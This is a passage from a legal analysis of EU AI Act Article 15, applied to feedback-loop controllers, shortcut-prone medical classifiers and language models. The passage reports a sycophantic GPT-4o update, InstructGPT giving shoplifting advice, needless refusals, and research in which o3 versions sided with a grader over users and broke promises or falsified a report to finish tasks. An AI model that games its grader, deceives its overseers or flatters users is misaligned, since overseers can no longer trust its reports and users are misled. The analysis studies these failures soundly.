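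It is unclear what "biased" means in the feedback-loop rule because the Act never defines bias, as Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions*. On a narrow reading, it means unfair treatment of people. Meding treats the rule as one of the Act's non-discrimination provisions. Deman (2026), in the student paper *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, quotes a definition from the Commission's impact assessment that refers to systematic and repeatable errors that "create unfair outcomes", for example by favouring one group of users. Deman's main illustration is predictive policing, where a system sends more officers to certain neighbourhoods, they record more offences there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. A controller that empties every well favours nobody, so the rule doesn't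 cover it on this reading.

On a broad reading, bias is any systematic lean in the wrong direction. The Act's rules on training data support this reading. Under Article 10(2)(f), providers must look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights *or* lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A bias can therefore matter because it endangers health, even if it disadvantages no particular group. The quoted words also describe the same kind of loop. Recital 67, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that biases may arise when a system is in use as well as from old data. Meding also thinks the legislators had a rather technical idea of bias in mind, concerned with the diversity of the data.

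The broad reading is better because it gives "bias" the same meaning in two articles that describe the same feedback loop, and because the word "possibly" in Article 15(4) suggests that providers must act before anyone has proved a bias. The controller consistently tends to take too much, which leaves it with data almost entirely about dry wells. However, Article 10 suggests that the outputs would be hard to call biased in the Act's sense if overuse cost the company money without threatening anyone's health, safety or rights.

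The company could have reduced the risk by letting the controller make its early mistakes in a simulator and releasing it only after it had learned restraint. Nolte and colleagues note that the requirements don't apply during development and testing, except for testing under real-world conditions, so a collapse in the simulator would not breach them. The company could also have added a fixed rule against draining the last few wells, since the table shows that nearly all the danger is there. On the broad reading, the controller breaches the feedback-loop rule if it did its early learning at the customer's site without such a limit.

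If a court preferred the narrow reading, the company would still have to satisfy paragraph 1. Whether or not the controller counts as biased, it plainly fails to perform consistently, because its output rises, falls almost to zero for a long time and then recovers. Unlike with the pump machine, this result doesn't depend on the choice of period.

### Causes and goals

The interaction clause depends on an error in the system or its surroundings, paragraph 5 on an outsider's attempt to interfere, and the feedback-loop rule on a bias that feeds back into learning. None of them depends on the goal the system was pursuing. An investigator could know that the valve agent's goal was to follow whichever machine is nearby and still not know which paragraph applies. A recording of the agent would not help, because it would look the same whether the controller was broken or planted. The investigator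 would have to find out where the controller came from and why it went wrong.

The pump machine has no such history. It had partly finished its job, with no bad partner, no attacker and no learning after release. Unless "error" includes the machine's own wrong choices, an assessor can rely only on the declared accuracy and the word "consistently".

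## Medical image classifiers that read a ruler or a hospital marker

Hospitals and clinics already use software that classifies medical images, so applying the AI Act to it is less hypothetical than applying it to game agents. Some of these classifiers have learned to rely on something in the picture other than the disease. Shah and colleagues recount that in 2018 Narla, Kuprel and colleagues noticed their skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler. Doctors presumably measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers tend to appear more often in training pictures of cancer. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious correlation.

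### Ink and scale bars on skin images

Julia Winkler and colleagues measured the effect of a similar cue in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The classifier they tested had learned from more than 120,000 skin images and had European approval as a medical device. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet ink from a surgical skin marker. They also cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink.

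| Pictures | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Specificity is the share of benign moles that the classifier labels benign. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random benign mole, so guessing would give 0.5.

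False alarms more than tripled when the ink was present. The moles were the same each time, so the ink is almost certainly the cause. Winkler and colleagues suspect that melanomas in the training images carried markings more often than benign moles did, but didn't establish this. The AUC fell only slightly, so the classifier was still responding to the moles themselves. The ink raised its scores, which pushed many benign moles over the alarm threshold.

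Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, ran a similar test on Moleanalyzer-pro, from the German company FotoFinder. They digitally added six scale bars, the small rulers found on some skin images, to pictures of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Four of the six lowered specificity from 87.9 per cent to between 43.9 per cent and zero, the level at which the classifier flagged every benign mole. One bar also reduced the AUC to 0.520, hardly better than guessing. The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity, so a manufacturer that tested only one of those would have missed the problem.

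### Pneumonia or hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on X-rays not used in training. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

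| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on a single source scored significantly lower on the other training source. Their scores in Indiana were not significantly lower than on their own source, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate decline. The score of the network trained on both sources fell significantly, from 0.931 in the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana.

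The 0.931 figure overstates the network's performance even at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The same network scored only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. Pooling the two groups raised the score because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH, so identifying the hospital greatly helped the network rank the pooled patients.

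A rule that labels every Mount Sinai X-ray positive and every NIH X-ray negative ignores what the X-rays show. It still correctly labels 14,515 of the 15,868 positive X-rays from the two sources (91.5 per cent) and 79.9 per cent of the negative ones. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two shares, here 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

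They also trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray. It misidentified 14 of 30,450 test images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the source. The researchers divided 100 of the NIH images into 49 regions each and found that, on average, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

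The best evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited this information comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues set the pneumonia rates themselves. Each training group had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both sources had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 in the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 in the pooled test but only 0.641 in Indiana. As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network's scores rose on patients from the training hospitals and fell on patients from elsewhere.

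These studies don't show how common shortcuts are in current medical products. They date from 2018 to 2021, and each examined cues the researchers had reason to suspect. Shah and colleagues would like to see estimates of how often a change in a feature that stayed fixed in training causes goal misgeneralization.

### Does a classifier have a goal?

Shah and colleagues count both kinds of classifier as examples of goal misgeneralization. The intended goals were to detect tumours and pneumonia, and the misgeneralized goals were to detect rulers and hospitals. The classifiers could still recognise features in images. A classifier can qualify because their definition doesn't require a system to have an inner goal.

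The objection about the mislabelled panda applies here too. A classifier may have no goal, in which case describing its goal as "detect rulers" only redescribes its mistakes. Langosco and colleagues formalised goal-directed behaviour only for reinforcement learning, where an observer can watch an agent use its skills, whereas a classifier produces only a label or a score.

The skin experiments partly answer this objection. With the ink cropped out, the classifier separated melanomas from benign moles almost perfectly, so it could still do the intended task. But "detect ink" describes its behaviour poorly, because it failed to flag 49 of the 107 marked benign moles, and Shah and colleagues require a near-optimal score. The scale bar fits their account better, because it made the classifier flag every benign mole. The pneumonia network also learned more than "detect the hospital", since a network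 that recognised nothing else would score about 0.5 within a single hospital, and this one scored higher.

The pneumonia network is also hard to classify as goal misgeneralization, which requires correct training feedback. Zech and colleagues admit that their labelling software was more liberal with Mount Sinai's X-rays, marking one as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may therefore come from the labels rather than the patients. To that extent, the network was rewarded for learning a labelling habit, which is closer to specification gaming.

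### How diagnostic software becomes high-risk

A classifier sold as diagnostic software is itself a medical device, so it can be high-risk without being a safety component. Its risk class under the device rules determines whether it needs the third-party assessment that would make it high-risk. The verdicts are based on the assumption that these classifiers need one.

Software inside a larger device can be harder to classify. Suppose an X-ray machine includes a program that puts urgent images at the top of the radiologist's list. Under the Omnibus, a system is also a safety component if its failure would endanger health. This program would probably qualify, even if its manufacturer described its purpose as efficiency, because a failure could leave a severe pneumonia at the bottom of the list.

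Medical devices fall under Annex I, so the August 2028 date applies to them. For classifiers already on the market by then, the length of the grace period will depend on whether retraining on new images counts as a significant design change. The recital on the grace period doesn't address this.

The Omnibus treats medical devices differently from machinery. It still refers to the two medical-device regulations as part of Section A of Annex I, where the Act applies alongside sector law.

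However, device rules could replace parts of Article 15. A new paragraph 13 in Article 2 allows the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 to be limited where Section A legislation gives equal or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must specify the affected systems and requirements by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start to apply to medical devices.

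The device rules seem unlikely to replace Article 15 entirely. If the Act complements product law without duplicating it, according to recital 37 of the Omnibus, the device rules don't already contain a full equivalent of Article 15. Even if the Commission did find an equivalent rule, a classifier that fails under Article 15 should generally fail under that rule too, because the rule has to provide protection that is at least as good.

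### The verdict on the skin classifiers

These classifiers come closer to an outright breach than the game agents because they were real products. Whether they breach the rules still depends on the permitted uses and the accuracy stated in their instructions. A skin classifier would breach the accuracy duty if its purpose covered pictures with ink or scale bars but its provider declared the specificity measured on pictures without them.

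A provider who declared only sensitivity, the share of melanomas caught, would hide the problem, because sensitivity rose from 95.7 to 100 per cent when Winkler and colleagues added ink. The harm falls on people with benign moles, who may undergo needless surgery. Sensitivity leaves them out, so on its own it doesn't reflect the purpose of telling benign moles from cancer.

Both studies recommend keeping the markings out of images meant for the classifier, though the scale-bar study allows for countermeasures. A provider could make unmarked images a condition of use. Doctors can see ink and scale bars, so unlike the waterworks with its leaks, they can tell when the condition isn't met. Marked images would then fall outside the accuracy duty.

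A warning in the manual would probably not satisfy the robustness duty, because it is foreseeable that busy doctors will photograph marked moles anyway. The classifier could prompt the user to frame the mole more tightly, or reject a picture in which it detects ink. Cropping by hand worked very well in the 2019 experiment, though automatic cropping would need its own test. Because such design measures are available, relying on the manual alone would be hard to defend under Article 9.

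Scale bars that vary between manufacturers are "inconsistencies" in the environment in the ordinary sense, so the robustness duty covers them even without the wider reading of "error". The argument is weaker for ink, which a doctor applies on purpose. With that reservation, the classifier would breach the robustness duty if its provider took no measure beyond a warning.

### The verdict on the pneumonia classifier

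Zech and colleagues' networks were research models, so we have to imagine a company that sells the network trained on both sources. The company would not need to change the network for its use to be high-risk.

| Stated purpose | AUC declared | Accuracy duty | Robustness duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hospital | 0.931, from the pooled test | Breach under stated conditions | Breach under stated conditions |
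| The two training hospitals | 0.931, from the pooled test | Breach under stated conditions | Depends on tests with other scanners and departments |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805, from Mount Sinai | Pass, if that level is appropriate | Depends on tests with other scanners and departments |
| Any hospital | Separate figures from several outside hospitals | Pass, if the lowest level is appropriate | Pass, if the company also took the known measures against shortcuts |

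The accuracy breach in the first row depends on customers' hospitals being similar to Indiana's. The decline from 0.931 to 0.815 means many more false alarms. With the threshold set to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the negative X-rays in the pooled test and 77 per cent in Indiana.

The robustness breach is also easier to establish than for the coin agent. Differences in image format between hospitals, like the one in Nolte and colleagues' X-ray example, are inconsistencies however the term is interpreted. A company that sells to any hospital can hardly argue that it couldn't foresee its system being used in a new one.

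An established way to find the problem is external validation, which tests a classifier on data from hospitals that supplied no training data. Zech and colleagues recommended it in 2018, ideally with a varied collection of hospitals. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested a product already on the market in Australian primary care clinics. External validation reveals a weak classifier but doesn't repair it. One possible repair is to balance the pneumonia rates in the training data, which removed the gap in scores between the training hospitals and Indiana in the experiment. It also lowered the score at the training hospitals, so a company that does this has to advertise a lower figure.

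The second row shows how an internal test set can hide a shortcut. The pooled figure of 0.931 is a correct measurement, and the company sells only to the hospitals it tested. But a doctor at Mount Sinai needs to know which Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia, and the network scores 0.805 on that task. Declaring the pooled figure without the separate figures would mislead both hospitals, contrary to recital 74.

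Limiting the purpose to one hospital makes an honest declaration easier but doesn't remove every shortcut. At Mount Sinai, another network correctly sorted all 6,254 test X-rays into ward and emergency images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). A classifier could therefore rely on signs of the department instead of the lungs, and its accuracy could fall when the hospital replaced a scanner. The company should test the classifier separately in each department and repeat the tests when equipment changes.

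External validation can also miss a shortcut that exists in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to detect the tube. It could score well at many hospitals and still miss patients who arrive at the emergency department without a tube. An accuracy figure measured mainly on treated patients would breach the accuracy duty if the company sold the classifier for first diagnosis. If the company sold it only for patients already under treatment, the figure might be valid, but doctors would learn little from the classifier that they didn't already know.

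## Language models that ask needless questions or give harmful answers

Unlike a medical classifier, whose labels define its one task, a language model can do many tasks and often learns which one to do only from the instructions and examples it receives in use. Shah and colleagues described two language models in 2022 that may have learned the wrong goal. Neither was part of a high-risk system, so the duty does not apply to them. But Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and systems that employers use to select job applicants. The verdicts below assume that a company builds one of these systems on the model in question.

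### Gopher's extra question

Gopher is a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Shah and colleagues gave it a short description of a task, followed by ten sample dialogues. In each dialogue, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as *q* + *f*, and the computer asks for the two unknown values and then gives the result. Gopher's parameters stayed fixed, and the ten dialogues served as its training data because it had to infer the task from them.

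The researchers then gave Gopher expressions with zero to three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, they used 100 randomly generated prompts and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer.

| Unknown variables | Questions needed | Questions Gopher typically asked before answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" After the user typed 6, Gopher answered 8. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, although no sample dialogue had either number of unknowns, so it had learned more than a fixed script. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. That goal fits all ten dialogues as well as the intended goal does. The description at the top of the prompt mentioned expressions with "zero or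 more unknown variables", but the examples evidently influenced Gopher more.

### A metric that counts needless questions

Gopher's final answers are correct in all three transcripts without unknowns that Shah and colleagues published, including the one for 6 + 2. Some of their transcripts with unknowns end in mistakes. For example, when the user said that *u* was −4, Gopher evaluated 6 + *u* as −4 instead of 2. An assessor who counted only correct answers would notice Gopher's arithmetic mistakes but miss its needless questions. According to *When and What to Ask* (2026), benchmarks typically give a model a complete query and judge only the final answer.

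Combining accuracy with the number of questions helps less than one might expect. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, tested assistants that question a simulated person to find out which New York benefits the household can claim. They start with F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed benefits and wrongly granted ones, and adjust it for *T*, the average number of dialogue turns:

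score = 100 × F1/(1 + *T*/100).

An assistant that always decides correctly scores 100 if it asks no questions and 99 if it asks one, so a needless question like Gopher's would lower its score by only one point.

The habit of asking needless questions is obvious when a test uses only complete queries and counts how often the model asks a question. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used such a test, with 250 complete queries that people had put to a commercial assistant. On a test like this, Gopher would probably have asked a question in close to 100 per cent of cases, where the ideal is zero.

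If a benefits assistant asks needless questions, as Gopher did, whether it breaches the accuracy duty depends on what the company promised. The assistant complies if the company promised only correct decisions, but a company may well promise more. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reproduces the instructions for an experimental assistant on US food benefits, which include asking "relevant and concise questions". If a company advertised such questions, and many applicants filled in every field, a figure for correct decisions alone would not reflect the assistant's purpose, and the assistant would breach the accuracy duty.

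A robustness breach is harder to establish. A complete application contains no error, fault or inconsistency, and even the wider reading of "error" has to be stretched to cover a needless question that leads to the right result. The phrase "otherwise undesirable behaviour" in recital 75 describes it better. The harm is small because the applicant only loses a little time and might mistype an income when giving it again. Prevention would also take almost no effort. One more sample dialogue, with no unknowns, might have been enough, though Shah and colleagues don't report trying it. Toles and colleagues' method is more dependable. A language model first turns the eligibility rules into a program, and the assistant asks a question only when the program stops because a value is missing.

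### Newer models ask too little

Language models now ask too few questions instead of too many. Zhang and colleagues removed information from their complete queries and gave the vague versions to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None asked a question in more than 11 per cent of cases. They usually guessed the missing information and answered.

Telling a model to ask more questions can make it ask needless ones, as Gopher did. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-27B under three conditions.

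| Condition | Asked about the vaguest queries | Asked about complete queries |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instruction that encourages questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Extra training that rewards useful questions | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask more often, but only training made it much better at telling when a question was necessary. These results come from a simulated user who cooperates fully, so real applicants would probably be harder to question.

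In a benefits assistant, asking too little is worse than asking an unnecessary question, because a wrong guess about someone's income can cost them money they are entitled to. A test on complete applications would not reveal this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that over half of 5,000 real queries lacked critical information, so the accuracy a company declared from such a test could be far from the assistant's actual accuracy. If the company promised that the assistant could handle ordinary applications, the assistant would breach the accuracy duty. It would probably breach the robustness duty too, even on the narrow reading, because forgetting to mention an income is an error by the applicant.

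The models seem able to ask useful questions but often don't. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports that reasoning models asked for missing information in only about half of incomplete maths problems, even when explicitly told that they could, though the questions they did ask were well aimed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers discourage questions by rewarding direct answers. If they are right, the feedback was wrong, and the failure is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization.

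### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

The second example from 2022 involves the same uncertainty about feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the main model to score highly with it. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless.

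When someone asked how to shoplift without getting caught, InstructGPT gave a long, practical answer. The untuned GPT-3 had only produced more questions like it. Training had apparently taught InstructGPT to answer questions well, and it did so even for a question it should have declined. Shah and colleagues speculate that nearly all the training questions were innocent. On innocent questions, a model that always answers informatively earns the same reward as one that does so only when the answer is harmless.

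They nevertheless list InstructGPT only as a "possible example". Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The labellers might therefore have ranked the shoplifting advice above a refusal, in which case the model did what it was trained to do.

The researchers later proposed a test for such cases, which asks whether the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the failure is goal misgeneralization, and if not, it is specification gaming. The researchers asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that the labellers would have disagreed with one another.

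That guess makes the test's result very sensitive to labellers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model learns to set the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log odds that a labeller prefers the first. If a share *p* of labellers prefers the refusal, a reward model that has learned this perfectly gives the refusal an advantage of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The advantage is +0.20 if 55 per cent prefer the refusal and −0.20 if 45 per cent do, so a swing of ten percentage points, or about four of the 40 labellers, would move the case from one category to the other. In practice a single labeller judged most comparisons, and labellers agreed only about 73 per cent of the time, so the result might have depended on which labeller saw the question.

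### Why the law can ignore the feedback

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: what the designers want (the "wish"), what they write into the training feedback (the "blueprint"), and what the system's behaviour reveals. Specification gaming is a mismatch between the wish and the blueprint, while goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the blueprint and the behaviour. Article 15 compares behaviour with the intended purpose, which is roughly the part of the wish that the provider has put in writing, and leaves out the blueprint.

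No duty in the European Commission's text of Article 15 depends on whether the feedback was wrong or merely incomplete. The article mentions training data only as something an attacker might manipulate, and learning only where it continues after release. A provider therefore can't defend a harmful answer by proving that its feedback was flawless, and its position is no better if the labellers asked for such answers. Article 10, which regulates training data, also treats the two faults alike, requiring the data to be, as far as possible, free of errors and complete.

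The difference between wrong and incomplete feedback still matters for repairs. A company with wrong feedback has to change its instructions and collect new rankings, while one with incomplete feedback needs more examples. The difference can also matter as evidence of what the company could foresee. Ouyang and colleagues stated that they let the model produce harmful answers on request and left refusals to later work. A provider that had such a document would struggle to claim that it could not foresee the shoplifting answer.

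The Act also removes a difficulty Ouyang and colleagues had in judging harm. They stopped asking labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because that required too much speculation about how people would use it. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to specify its use, so testers can judge answers against that use.

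### The verdict on harmful advice

Suppose a company builds a hiring assistant on InstructGPT, and a recruiter asks it how to reject pregnant applicants without leaving evidence. If the assistant gives practical advice and the company had promised help with lawful recruitment, the assistant has failed at its stated purpose. This failure would not show up in the main result reported by Ouyang and colleagues, that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons, because most of the requests were ordinary. A company that declared only a figure of this kind would breach the accuracy duty. The failure could not arise if the company had promised only to rank CVs and offered no way to ask questions.

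The recruiter's request isn't an error or a fault. The rule on attacks in paragraph 5 doesn't apply either, because the recruiter is an authorised user who didn't try to trick the model. A robustness breach therefore depends on reading paragraph 4 in the light of recital 75, which refers to "harmful" behaviour. On that reading the company has a weak defence, because Ouyang and colleagues warned that language models should decide eligibility for jobs only with great care, if at all.

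A company can no longer argue, as it might have in 2022, that nobody has a good method for refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's recent models were close to perfect on its older test of forbidden requests, which had become too easy to be informative. OpenAI had also begun to train models to give a safe partial answer where possible, instead of only complying or refusing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refused harmless ones less often. Both improvements matter in a hiring assistant. For example, a model that refuses every question about pregnancy can't explain maternity rights.

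A company that switches to a newer model can't assume that it is safer in every respect. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses and very few needless refusals. But in September it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave somewhat more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than other recent Claude models.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to restore the earlier version on 28 April, which took about a day.

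According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports an earlier, simpler explanation, that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

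The feedback was wrong on either account, so the episode looks like specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment, even though it had all the training data. An outside authority would find the cause much harder to establish, but Article 15 wouldn't require it to do so.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial as well as on the reward.

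ChatGPT was not a high-risk system, and separate rules cover general-purpose models, so the duty does not cover the episode itself. But suppose a benefits assistant runs on a model that receives such an update. An applicant writes that savings surely don't count, the assistant agrees and approves the claim, and the applicant later has to repay the money. To use invented numbers, suppose one applicant in five adds a mistaken belief like this, and the assistant decides 60 per cent of those cases correctly, compared with 95 per cent when applicants state only facts. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60, or 88 per cent, so a company that had declared 95 per cent would breach the accuracy duty.

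The robustness duty fits this case better than it fits Gopher or InstructGPT. An applicant's mistaken belief is an error even on the narrow reading, and it reaches the system through interaction with a person. The risk was also foreseeable, because OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage it.

OpenAI showed within four months that sycophancy could also be prevented. When training GPT-5, it scored sample answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. A provider who copies this method should confirm the result with a measure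 not used in training, to avoid repeating the mistake with the ratings. It should also check for overcorrection. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but still had a problem with "wet blanket" responses.

The benefits assistant would therefore breach both duties if the company promised correct decisions for ordinary applicants and adopted the update without testing how the model responds to people who are wrong. The company would be the provider of the assistant, not OpenAI. It might not know that the model had changed, since OpenAI admits that it didn't announce the update proactively and that its release notes lacked detail. Paragraph 1 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, so the company should stay on a fixed version of the model until it has tested the next one.

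Keeping the old version is also the kind of backup plan that paragraph 4 mentions. OpenAI had one and used it within days, after monitoring early use and hearing from users. A benefits office couldn't rely on the same warning, because applicants seldom complain about a decision in their favour.

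## Language models trained to satisfy a grader

The GPT-4o update made the model flatter its users, probably in part because user ratings had become part of its reward. Developers also train language models on tasks that a program can score. For example, a coding model writes software and gets a reward if the software passes an automatic grader's tests. The developers want software that works, but the reward depends on what the grader can check.

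A model could respond to this training by learning to write good software, or by learning to work out what the grader checks and supply that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is roughly information the model has absorbed and acts on. High reward alone doesn't make a model a reward-seeker. For example, a boat-racing agent that circles forever to collect points isn't one, because it has no notion of a grader.

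The two kinds of model behave differently only when the grader is wrong or absent. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a note attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even ones. An intermediate version of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should ignore the user and satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript because it was striking, but across their tests of this kind, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of runs.

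### How an unrewarded habit spreads

Nobody has to reward a model for thinking about its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains the process with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if *w* is the reward of an answer and *z* is 1 when the answer shows some trait and 0 when it doesn't, then

change in the trait's share = covariance of *w* and *z* / average *w*.

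Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 answers involve reasoning about the grader and receive an average reward of 0.8, while the other 80 average 0.6. The overall average is 0.64, and the covariance between reward and reasoning about the grader is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.64), or 0.032. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share involving such reasoning rises by 0.032/0.64, or 5 percentage points, to 25 per cent. After ten such rounds it is about 82 per cent. Real training algorithms don't follow this proportional rule exactly.

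The researchers first tested the idea on a small artificial policy that was rewarded only for the quality of its actions. They gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The trait could not spread if no action had it to begin with.

### Two copies with opposite information

Watching a model that has a good grader won't reveal whether it is a reward-seeker, so Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had learned about the grader. They trained two copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If each copy then writes code in its grader's preferred style, the model is following the grader's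 preference over the leadership's.

The second authority is necessary because a helpful model might assume that users like whatever the grader likes. Models made this assumption in early trials with only one authority. The researchers used documents to convey the preferences because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

They tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified who each version had been trained to please, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

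Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each version and compared the copies' coding style in 14 evaluations. The tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

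Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To get the access it needed for a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed the two.

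| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It stopped lying when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the developers' leadership now wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

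This is good evidence about one training run, but it may not hold for others. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that retraining on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Faults in the documents could favour one authority over another, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew between the early and late versions.

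### Was the feedback correct?

Whether the o3 result is goal misgeneralization depends on how accurately o3's graders judged its work during training. If they were right on every training task, a model that learned to pursue their approval acquired a misgeneralized goal. If they sometimes rewarded tricks or broken promises, the model was gaming its specification. Højmark and colleagues don't establish which happened, so the case is undecided.

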